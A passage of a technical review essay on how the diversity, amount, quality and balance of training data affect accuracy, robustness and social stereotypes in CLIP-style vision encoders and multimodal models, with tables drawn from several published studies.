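They suggest that the varied cues taught the model a general skill of attending to the whole scene, which would be strong evidence for diversity. But the same training cut accuracy on ordinary questions from 81.2% to 67.2%. The model may partly have learned to avoid the obvious answer, which works when every training question is misleading. Mixing in ordinary questions gave a better balance, with 64.8% accuracy on the misleading questions and 74.5% on the ordinary ones.

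In a further experiment, the researchers kept the training set the same size and replaced a growing share of the ordinary questions with misleading ones. Accuracy on unseen cues rose, but the replacements increased both the number of misleading examples and the number of different cues. A test of diversity alone would keep the number of misleading examples fixed and compare, say, 800 examples of 80 cues with 800 examples of eight.

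### Stereotypes, encoder size and the source of the data

Models can also learn social stereotypes from their data, and here too the effect of size is inconsistent. *Data Matters Most* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2025) compared a smaller and a larger CLIP encoder trained on three datasets: OpenAI's private collection of 400 million images, LAION-400M and LAION-2B. The paper tested how readily each model matched faces with captions about crime, coldness and weakness.

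Their measure of bias, called skew, is the relative gap between two groups. If a model links 12% of one group's portraits to crime and 8% of another's, the skew is (12 − 8)/8 = 0.5. The table shows the published skews averaged over the three kinds of caption, with an arrow from the smaller encoder's value to the larger one's. FairFace contains cropped faces, and PATA shows people in settings such as offices.

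| Training data | Gender, FairFace | Gender, PATA | Race, FairFace | Race, PATA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 400 million | 0.46 → 0.19 | 0.48 → 0.14 | 0.87 → 1.90 | 1.31 → 0.68 |
| LAION-400M | 0.32 → 1.12 | 0.75 → 1.14 | 0.70 → 1.10 | 0.33 → 0.87 |
| LAION-2B | 0.50 → 1.21 | 0.71 → 0.57 | 0.52 → 1.53 | 0.61 → 1.66 |

The larger encoder had less skew in three of four cases with OpenAI's data, but more in seven of eight with LAION's data. The LAION result is similar to the widening stereotype gaps in *VMDT*. The effect of a larger encoder therefore seems to depend on the data, but the comparison does not isolate size because the larger encoder also uses smaller image patches and higher-resolution images.

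Al Sahili and colleagues also report that moving from LAION-400M to LAION-2B made bias worse throughout, but in their own figures average skew rose in five of the eight comparisons and fell in three.

Skew is also unstable when the label is rare. A gap of 4 percentage points gives a skew of 4 when the rates are 1% and 5%, but only 0.19 when they are 21% and 25%. The crime captions account for most of the skew in the table, yet the LAION models assigned them to only 3% to 6% of FairFace portraits, and the OpenAI models to 8% and 13%. Some of the LAION models' higher gender skew may therefore come from the smaller denominator.

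Two other studies offer some support for the claim that larger web datasets strengthen stereotypes. *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) found that the rate of hateful text was nearly 12% higher in LAION-2B's captions than in LAION-400M's. With the same encoder, models trained on the larger dataset were twice as likely as those trained on the smaller one to label Black women's faces "criminal", and five times as likely to label Black men's faces that way. *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* (Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues, 2024) studied 43 CLIP models and found that only those trained on the largest dataset had learned human-like impressions of traits that a face cannot reveal, such as trustworthiness.

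### Which factor predicts bias best

Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, examined many more models: 131, trained on 26 datasets. They measured how closely a model associates two groups, X and Y, with pleasant and unpleasant things. For each word or image w in either group, they calculated

s(w) = average similarity of w to pleasant items − average similarity of w to unpleasant items

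and then the effect size

d = (average s over X − average s over Y) / standard deviation of s over both groups

A positive d means that the model associates X with pleasantness more strongly than it does Y. The researchers chose X to be the group that people are known to associate more with pleasantness. For example, X was European American names or faces, and Y was African American ones.

A regression on 3,406 effect sizes (d) used parameter count, data size, architecture and dataset family as predictors, and only dataset family was statistically significant. Effect sizes were 0.61 higher for models trained on DFN data than for models trained on CC12M, whose makers had replaced personal names in the captions with the word "person". For seven other families, including LAION, WebLI and OpenAI's data, they were 0.31 to 0.40 higher than for CC12M.

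DFN uses a neural network to select high-quality image-caption pairs. Ghate and colleagues concluded that filtering for quality tends to increase bias, but that conclusion depends heavily on DFN. DataComp is also filtered, but its coefficient (0.36) is slightly lower than that of CommonPool (0.40), the collection it is drawn from.

The regression also includes associations that have nothing to do with people. Two of the five test categories measure whether models associate pleasantness more with flowers than with insects, and more with musical instruments than with weapons. More accurate models had stronger associations of this kind, with correlations of 0.44 to 0.82 depending on whether the test used words or images. DFN models are among the most accurate, so part of their high coefficient may come from these two categories. A regression on the social tests alone would be better evidence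 about stereotypes.

### From the dataset to the model

The evidence of how bias gets from the data into the model is more direct for gender. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used automatic tools to find nearly 200 million people in the dataset's images and label their apparent gender and race. About 42% appeared to be men and 35% women. Around 28% appeared white, four times as many as in the next largest group, but more than half of the people have no race label because the tools could not assign one.

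Crime-related captions are more common for some of these groups than for others. The researchers retrieved the images whose captions contain any of 63 crime-related words. Compared with their share of the whole dataset, men were overrepresented in these images by 57%, people who appeared Black by 51% and people who appeared Middle Eastern by 206%. White and East Asian people were underrepresented by 22%. The race labels are uncertain, since even human annotators agreed with each other only moderately, but labelling errors are unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one for Middle Eastern people.

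Girrbach and colleagues then calculated, for more than 2,000 words for roles and occupations, such as "sailor", how often each word accompanied images of women in the data and how strongly CLIP associated it with women. A linear fit between the two measures accounted for 57% to 71% of the variation in CLIP's associations, depending on which photographs they used to test CLIP. The results were similar for 12 CLIP models and for two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. For race, there were too few examples to reach a conclusion.

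This is good evidence that a model's gender associations largely follow the proportions in its data, so adding more images with the same proportions probably wouldn't remove them. But it doesn't rule out an effect of model size. If a larger model exaggerated every association by half, the points would fit a straight line just as well, and the line would only be steeper. Finding out whether size amplifies the biases would require a separate measurement.

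### Why filtering can help on one measure and hurt on another

Models trained on DFN-5B, the larger version of the DFN data, did well in the survey by Sarridis and colleagues, averaging 77.0% on UrbanCars. Yet DFN data had the highest coefficient in Ghate and colleagues' regression. Both results could be correct, because a quality filter checks whether a caption fits its image, not who appears in which role.

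For example, suppose a dataset has 1,000 images with the word "nurse" in the caption. The captions of 600 are accurate, and 80% of the nurses in those images are women. The other 400 images are unrelated to their captions, and half the people in them are women.

| Images captioned "nurse" | Women | Men | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate captions | 480 | 120 | 80% |
| Mismatched captions | 200 | 200 | 50% |
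| All images, before filtering | 680 | 320 | 68% |
| After a perfect quality filter | 480 | 120 | 80% |

After filtering, every caption is correct, so a model can learn more easily what a nurse looks like. The association between nurses and women in the data is also stronger, because mismatched captions no longer dilute it. Similarly, removing bad captions could help a model recognise a pickup in a city while strengthening any stereotypes in the accurate captions. Neither study tested this explanation, but it fits the finding that more accurate models also have stronger associations with flowers and insects.

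### Balancing the training data

If stereotypes follow the proportions in the data, changing those proportions should weaken them. *CLIP the Bias* (Alabdulmohsin, Wang et al., 2024) tested this by training more than 150 models, some on the original WebLI data and some on a balanced version. The balanced version left out about 10% of the examples so that men and women appeared equally often overall and gender no longer predicted occupation.

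Balancing the training data reduced both a general preference for "man" over "woman" and the association between gender and occupation. The general preference, measured on images where neither word was a better fit, fell when training switched to balanced data for the last 10%, but not when the model trained on more of the original data. Longer training on the original data strengthened the association with occupation, which balanced data reduced more slowly, in proportion to its share of the training. A developer who wants to weaken occupational stereotypes would therefore do better to balance the data from the start than to correct the model at the end.

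The researchers also trained two SigLIP models on 10 billion quality-filtered examples each, one with balancing and one without. They then showed each model a man and a woman and asked which was the nurse, the pilot and so on. The table gives each model's largest gap, across occupations, between how often it chose the man and how often it chose the woman.

| | Filtered data | Filtered and balanced data |
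|---|---|---|
| Gender gap, FairFace portraits | 38.8 points | 29.9 points |
| Gender gap, UTKFace portraits | 38.2 points | 33.7 points |
| Gender gap, MIAP everyday photographs | 28.4 points | 20.5 points |
| ImageNet accuracy | 77.0% | 77.5% |
| Finding the right caption for an image (MS-COCO, top five) | 86.0% | 87.1% |

Balancing made the model less biased without making it less accurate. Because the balanced dataset was smaller, this is also one of the clearest cases in which the composition of the data mattered independently of its amount. But most of the gap remained. On FairFace, the balanced model still chose one gender about 65% of the time for its most stereotyped occupation, compared with 69% before balancing.

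One reason may be that stereotypes can survive through related concepts. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues note that a model could still link pilots with men after balancing, because cockpits look like machines and machines appear with men in other images. They also tried removing the links between gender and many such concepts. In their smaller experiments, this reduced the general preference for "man", but occupational stereotypes were worse than with simple balancing, probably because the algorithm could not satisfy so many conditions at once.

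## Whether diversity can be separated from amount and quality, and whether it needs a large model

The balanced version of WebLI weakened gender stereotypes even though it was smaller than the original, so the composition of data can matter independently of its amount. Most studies cited in favour of diversity don't separate the two so clearly. Separating them requires a measure of diversity and experiments that hold the number of examples fixed. Several such experiments exist for vision encoders. Two also varied the size of the encoder, and in both the larger encoder benefited more from broader data.

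### Measuring diversity

*The Vendi Score* measures the diversity of a set of images from how similar they are to each other. Someone first chooses a function that rates the similarity of any two images, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical. For n images, these ratings fill an n × n matrix K. The score is

VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of K/n, a set of numbers that summarise the matrix and here add up to 1. If the images fall into groups of identical copies, and the groups have nothing in common, each non-zero eigenvalue is simply one group's share of the set. Four images then give these results:

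| Four images | Non-zero eigenvalues | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| All identical | 1 | 1 |
| Two matching pairs | 1/2, 1/2 | 2 |
| All different | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 4 |

For the two pairs, the sum is −(½ log ½ + ½ log ½) = log 2, and exp(log 2) = 2, so the set is as diverse as two completely different images. The score separates variety from amount in the sense that copying every image a thousand times would leave the shares, and so the score, unchanged.

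It can also detect missing combinations. Suppose two images have a similarity of 0.5 if they share only a colour or only a shape, and 0 if they share neither. Two red squares and two blue circles score 2. A red square, a red circle, a blue square and a blue circle have eigenvalues of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and score 2.83. Both sets contain two colours and two shapes, so a count of concepts would miss the difference. That difference mattered a great deal in the grid experiments by Uselis and colleagues.

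The score does not measure quality. A picture of random static, or an abusive image unlike anything else in the set, would raise it more than another good photograph of a dog. If the similarity function compares only the images, wrong captions have no effect on the score. *The Vendi Score* therefore recommends using the score alongside a measure of quality. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) adds versions that are more sensitive to rare items or to duplicates, and recommends reporting one of each.

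Once a network has turned each of n images into d features, the number of calculations needed to measure diversity grows as d²n, in proportion to the number of images. Even for large datasets, a harder problem than computation is that the result depends on which differences the network can detect. If it can't tell two regional dances apart, a dataset with both will look no more diverse than a dataset with one. The training experiments below use rougher stand-ins for diversity, such as the number of sources or languages.

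### Adding sources

Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Quality Not Quantity*, tested whether mixing data sources makes CLIP more robust. They collected image-caption pairs from six sources, including Flickr, Reddit, Wikipedia and the stock-photo site Shutterstock. They trained models with the same type of image encoder, mostly on 15 million pairs or fewer. They then compared the models' effective robustness, as Fang and colleagues had.

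No source was best on every test. Shutterstock gave the best results on sketches, and Reddit on objects at odd angles and in odd places. Wikipedia's images, though carefully curated, did not always beat sources with little filtering.

To test whether combining sources would give a model the strengths of each, the team replaced half of a 15-million-pair Flickr dataset with pairs from LAION, keeping the total the same. The model's robustness fell between that of a model trained only on Flickr and one trained only on LAION, and it moved smoothly from one to the other as the proportions changed. Using all 30 million pairs did not change the pattern, so it was not caused by having fewer pairs from each source. Averaging the outputs of two separately trained models gave about the same robustness as training one model on the mixture, which suggests that the mixture taught the model little beyond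 what the sources taught separately.

On each test, the best single source was more robust than the mixture. A developer who doesn't know which unusual images users will submit might still prefer the mixture, because it avoids the worst result on each test.

Adding a source probably helps most when it supplies something the existing data lacks. This may reconcile the result with Kempf and colleagues' finding that adding paintings and clip art to photographs improved accuracy on sketches. Their starting set contained almost nothing except photographs, while Flickr and LAION are both already broad collections.

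Relevance can also make up for having far less data. Feuer and colleagues trained a standard classifier on 2.4 million labelled images and found it about as robust as a CLIP model trained on 400 million, with the same type of image encoder. Their test covered only 100 classes, and they selected the training images for those classes. The CLIP model could recognise far more classes, so the result doesn't mean that 2.4 million images can replace 400 million in general.

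### How often a concept must appear

A model may handle a concept poorly even if the concept appears in its training data. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) compared how often concepts appear in four training datasets, the largest being LAION-400M, with how well CLIP models handle those concepts in 17 classification tests and two image-search tests. In these tests, steady improvement on a concept required exponentially more examples of it.

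Enlarging a dataset at random eventually covers rare concepts, but very inefficiently. Suppose, for example, that accuracy on a concept rises by 10 points each time its number of examples grows tenfold, and that one image in a million shows a certain musical instrument. A dataset of 400 million images would contain about 400 pictures of it, so a 10-point gain would require about 4,000. A developer collecting images at random would need a dataset of 4 billion to get that many, while one searching for the instrument directly would need to add only 3,600 pictures.

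Rebalancing is a cheaper alternative. Chuang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MetaCLIP 2*, describe a method that starts from a list of about 500,000 concepts taken from Wikipedia and the dictionary-like database WordNet. It counts how many captions mention each concept and sets a threshold t. A caption that mentions a concept with fewer than t matches always stays in. For a more common concept, the chance of keeping a caption is

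t / number of matches

With t = 170,000, the value used for an English dataset of 2.5 billion pairs, a concept with 17 million matches keeps about 1% of them (more if the captions also mention rarer concepts). This makes the dataset smaller and more evenly spread over concepts, and it requires no judgement of each example's quality.

### Choosing a small training set

Results for diversity are less encouraging in selection studies for full multimodal models. The DCVLR challenge at the 2025 NeurIPS conference asked teams to choose about 10,000 examples to train a model to reason about images. According to *DCVLR Competition Results* (Elachqar, 2025), 59 teams registered. The final leaderboard (DCVLR, 2025) lists eight, and four of them made the starting model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, worse. The winners raised its accuracy from 38.8% to 46.1%.

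Shin, Buriek and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Curation for Multimodal Reasoning under Fixed Training Protocols*, explain how they won with only 1,000 examples and what they learned from further experiments. They started from the available dataset that most resembled the main test. They then had the model attempt each question 16 times and used the number of correct answers to judge difficulty. In the later experiments, every training set in this table had 1,000 examples:

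| Examples chosen | Accuracy after training | Variation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 47.5% | ±1.0 |
| Solved at most 3 times in 16 | 47.2% | ±2.3 |
| Solved at most 8 times in 16 | 49.1% | ±0.2 |
| Solved at least 15 times in 16 | 44.0% | ±2.4 |

Questions that were hard but solvable worked best. Adding more random examples did not help, and accuracy was 46.7% with 10,000. The team also tried to diversify the selection by balancing categories or clusters of similar examples. Some versions beat simple random-style baselines, but none beat choosing by difficulty, and combining diversity with difficulty did not improve results further. On a second dataset, choosing by difficulty gave 46.4% and spreading the choice over clusters gave 45.3%.

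This is a negative result for diversity, but a limited one. Shin and colleagues ran several of the diversity tests only once or a few times, and random subsets differed by about a point between runs, so a gap of 1.1 points could be chance. The challenge also gave diversity little opportunity to help, because nearly half of the test questions came from one benchmark about academic papers, LiveXivTQA, and a narrow training set suits such a narrow test. The winning model improved by 17.7 points on LiveXivTQA but got worse on six of the other nine benchmarks. If all ten counted equally, its average would have risen by only about 1.3 points.

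Other selection studies show that data matters a great deal without showing that diversity does. In *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026), DatologyAI, a data-curation company, changed only the data and kept the model design, training method and computation fixed. Its curation raised the average score over 20 benchmarks by 11.7 points, but the study does not show how much of the gain came from quality and how much from variety. *HoneyBee* (2025) compares reasoning datasets using small subsets of similar size, which removes differences in amount but still does not separate quality from variety.

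All of these studies measured accuracy, but a training set chosen to improve reasoning could still weaken refusals, as vision training did in Zong and colleagues' experiments.

### What quality filters remove

A Google study shows the conflict between quality and variety more clearly. For *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) collected 100 billion image-text pairs from the web, ten times as many as in the largest earlier dataset they knew of. They removed harmful images and personal information but otherwise filtered very little.

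To test filtering, they made three English datasets of 5 billion pairs each. One was a random sample. They filtered the other two for pairs whose image and text matched well, using a CLIP model for one and their own classifier for the other. They trained the same type of encoder on each dataset. The table gives accuracy after 30 billion training examples, counting repeats.

| Training data | Common benchmarks | Cultural tests | Guessing the country of a household photograph |
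|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 76.8% | 50.5% | 27.5% |
| Filtered with CLIP | 77.9% | 45.0% | 17.2% |
| Filtered with the classifier | 76.6% | 38.2% | 12.2% |

The CLIP filter raised scores on the common benchmarks by about a point but lowered them on the cultural tests by more than five points. All three datasets had the same size and language, so neither can explain the difference. A filter learns what a good pair looks like from its own training data, and it may reject images unlike those in that data.

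The size of the loss depends on what the cultural tests measure. The CLIP filter lowered scores by 8 to 10 points on the three tests where the model has to identify where a photograph was taken, but by only 1 to 2 points on the other three, where it has to recognise objects or landmarks from around the world. *VMDT* counts the ability to locate a video as a privacy risk, so part of the loss might be welcome. The classifier did more obvious damage, cutting accuracy on landmarks from 55.8% to 29.8%.

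The effect on social bias also varied. Models trained on the CLIP-filtered data had a weaker general bias toward the label "male", whereas Ghate and colleagues had linked quality filtering to stronger biases.

Developers can recover some coverage without collecting new images. The Google team took seven languages that each made up between 0.001% and 0.267% of the raw data and repeated their examples until each reached 1%. Models then did better in those languages and slightly worse in others. The encoder trained on the full dataset lost 0.3 points on ImageNet. The images and the amount of training stayed the same, and only the proportions changed.

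### Adding languages at two model sizes

If a model has to learn more from broader data, a small model may lack the capacity. One version of this problem is the curse of multilinguality, in which a model trained on many languages often does worse in English than a model trained on English alone. Chuang and colleagues tested whether a larger CLIP model avoids it.

They trained two designs, ViT-L/14 and ViT-H/14, whose image encoders normally have about 300 million and 630 million parameters. The narrow dataset was in English, and the broad one added captions in other languages along with their images. This table gives the accuracy on ImageNet with English labels:

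| | English data | Worldwide data |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model (ViT-L/14) | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Larger model (ViT-H/14) | 80.4% | 81.3% |

With the broader data, the smaller model scored 0.7 points lower and the larger one 0.9 points higher. Two averages over wider sets of English tests show the same pattern. On one set of 26 tests, the smaller model's average fell from 69.5% to 67.2%, while the larger one's rose from 72.6% to 74.5%.

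The worldwide models also trained for longer. Only 44% of the worldwide data was in English, so the team increased the number of pairs seen from 13 billion to 29 billion to keep the amount of English the same. When they trained the larger model on only 13 billion worldwide pairs, it scored 79.5%, less than a point below the English-only model, even though it had seen less than half as much English. The larger model's gain therefore required extra training as well as extra parameters.

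The team did not report the same shorter run for the smaller model. But a shortage of English is less likely to explain that model's loss, because it was trained on as much English as its English-only counterpart. A lack of capacity is a reasonable explanation.

Poor data preparation can cause a similar loss. In a MetaCLIP 2 test with a much smaller encoder, an English-only model scored 67.5% on ImageNet. A multilingual version scored 61.1% when the team used the English threshold for rare concepts in every language, and 64.7% with a suitable threshold for each one. Better balancing removed more than half of the loss without adding parameters. DatologyAI similarly attributes many multilingual losses in text-only models to correctable problems in data quality and composition. In its experiments, better English data also improved results in 12 of 13 other languages. The company sells this kind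 of data work, but the MetaCLIP 2 results support part of its argument.

The broader data helped most where English captions have obvious gaps. With 13 billion pairs in each case, the larger model recognised 52.8% of landmarks from 84 countries after training on English data and 65.8% after training on worldwide data. Because the model size and the number of pairs were the same, the gain can be attributed to variety. But on photographs of household items from different countries, accuracy was 37.2% with either dataset, and on another set of everyday objects it rose by less than a percentage point. Household objects may look similar enough across countries, or be common enough in English-language data, that worldwide captions add little.

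### Small and large models on narrow and broad data

Google's study makes a wider comparison, training encoders of three sizes on 1 billion, 10 billion or all 100 billion pairs. The smaller datasets were random samples of the full one, so average quality was the same. Every model trained on 100 billion examples in total, so the 1-billion-pair dataset was repeated 100 times. Using a larger dataset therefore replaces repeated images with new ones, including many more rare ones, without extra computation.

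The table compares the smallest encoder (ViT-B, normally about 90 million parameters) with the largest (ViT-H). The figures are average accuracies calculated from the published error rates.

| Test | Small model, 1 billion pairs | Small model, 100 billion pairs | Large model, 1 billion pairs | Large model, 100 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common benchmarks | 63.8% | 64.9% | 72.7% | 75.5% |
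| Objects and landmarks from around the world | 58.4% | 60.1% | 65.3% | 69.7% |
| Guessing where a photograph was taken | 29.5% | 32.4% | 41.3% | 51.4% |
| Matching images and captions in seven rare languages | 8.8% | 16.8% | 13.4% | 29.1% |

In every row, broader data helped the large model more than the small one. On guessing locations, the large model gained about 10 points and the small one 3. Economists call two inputs complements when having more of one makes the other more valuable, and data and model size fit that description here. The size of the effect is the difference between the two gains:

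(large, broad − large, narrow) − (small, broad − small, narrow)

For the MetaCLIP 2 figures on ImageNet, this is 0.9 − (−0.7) = 1.6 points. For Google's location tests it is about 7 points.

Repetition could also explain this pattern. A large model may memorise a dataset it has seen 100 times, and would then gain more from new images even if they were no more varied. The step from 10 billion to 100 billion pairs is a better test because even the smaller dataset is repeated only ten times. Over that step, the largest model improved by less than 0.1 points on the common benchmarks, so repetition was apparently no longer hurting it much. But it improved by 2.8 points in the rare languages, compared with 2.1 for the middle-sized model and 1.1 for the smallest. Better coverage of rare material is a more likely explanation for this than less repetition.

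The same table shows that which factor matters more depends on what is tested. Moving to the large model while keeping the narrow data raised accuracy by about 9 points on the common benchmarks and 12 on locations. Giving the small model the broad data raised it by only 1 and 3 points, respectively. But in the rare languages, the broad data raised accuracy by 8 points and the larger model by less than 5.

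Telugu, which makes up less than 0.04% of the web, is an extreme case. Given an image, the large model trained on 1 billion pairs found the right Telugu caption 3.6% of the time. The small model trained on 100 billion pairs found it 19.5% of the time, and the large model trained on the same data found it 34.7% of the time. For Maori, the large model's success rate stayed at about 1% even with 100 billion pairs.

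These comparisons are between a sevenfold increase in parameters and a hundredfold increase in distinct images. A larger model needs more computation for every example, while the broader dataset needed no extra training but would be much more expensive to collect and store.

More data also left some fairness problems unchanged. The large model labeled a random image "male" rather than "female" about 87% of the time, whether it was trained on 1 billion or 100 billion pairs. Its accuracy gap between world regions narrowed from 3.6 to 2.7 points, but the gap between household photographs from the richest and poorest homes stayed at about 32 points. This is not surprising, since the larger random samples kept the same proportions.

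The need for a large model may matter for current multimodal models, because even the largest Qwen3-VL model has a small vision encoder. That encoder is closer in size to the MetaCLIP 2 model that lost accuracy from broader data than to the one that gained accuracy.

It is less clear how much of the benefit carries over to a full multimodal model. Google's researchers joined their middle-sized encoders to PaliGemma, which includes a language model, and trained it on a range of tasks. Replacing the encoder trained on 1 billion pairs with the one trained on 100 billion raised the average score by 0.2 or 0.3 points, depending on whether the encoder was trained further. Captions in 36 languages barely improved either. One possible reason is that a CLIP-style model learns languages largely in its text encoder. Developers discard that part when they attach the vision encoder to a language model,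 so the gains in Telugu may have been lost with it.
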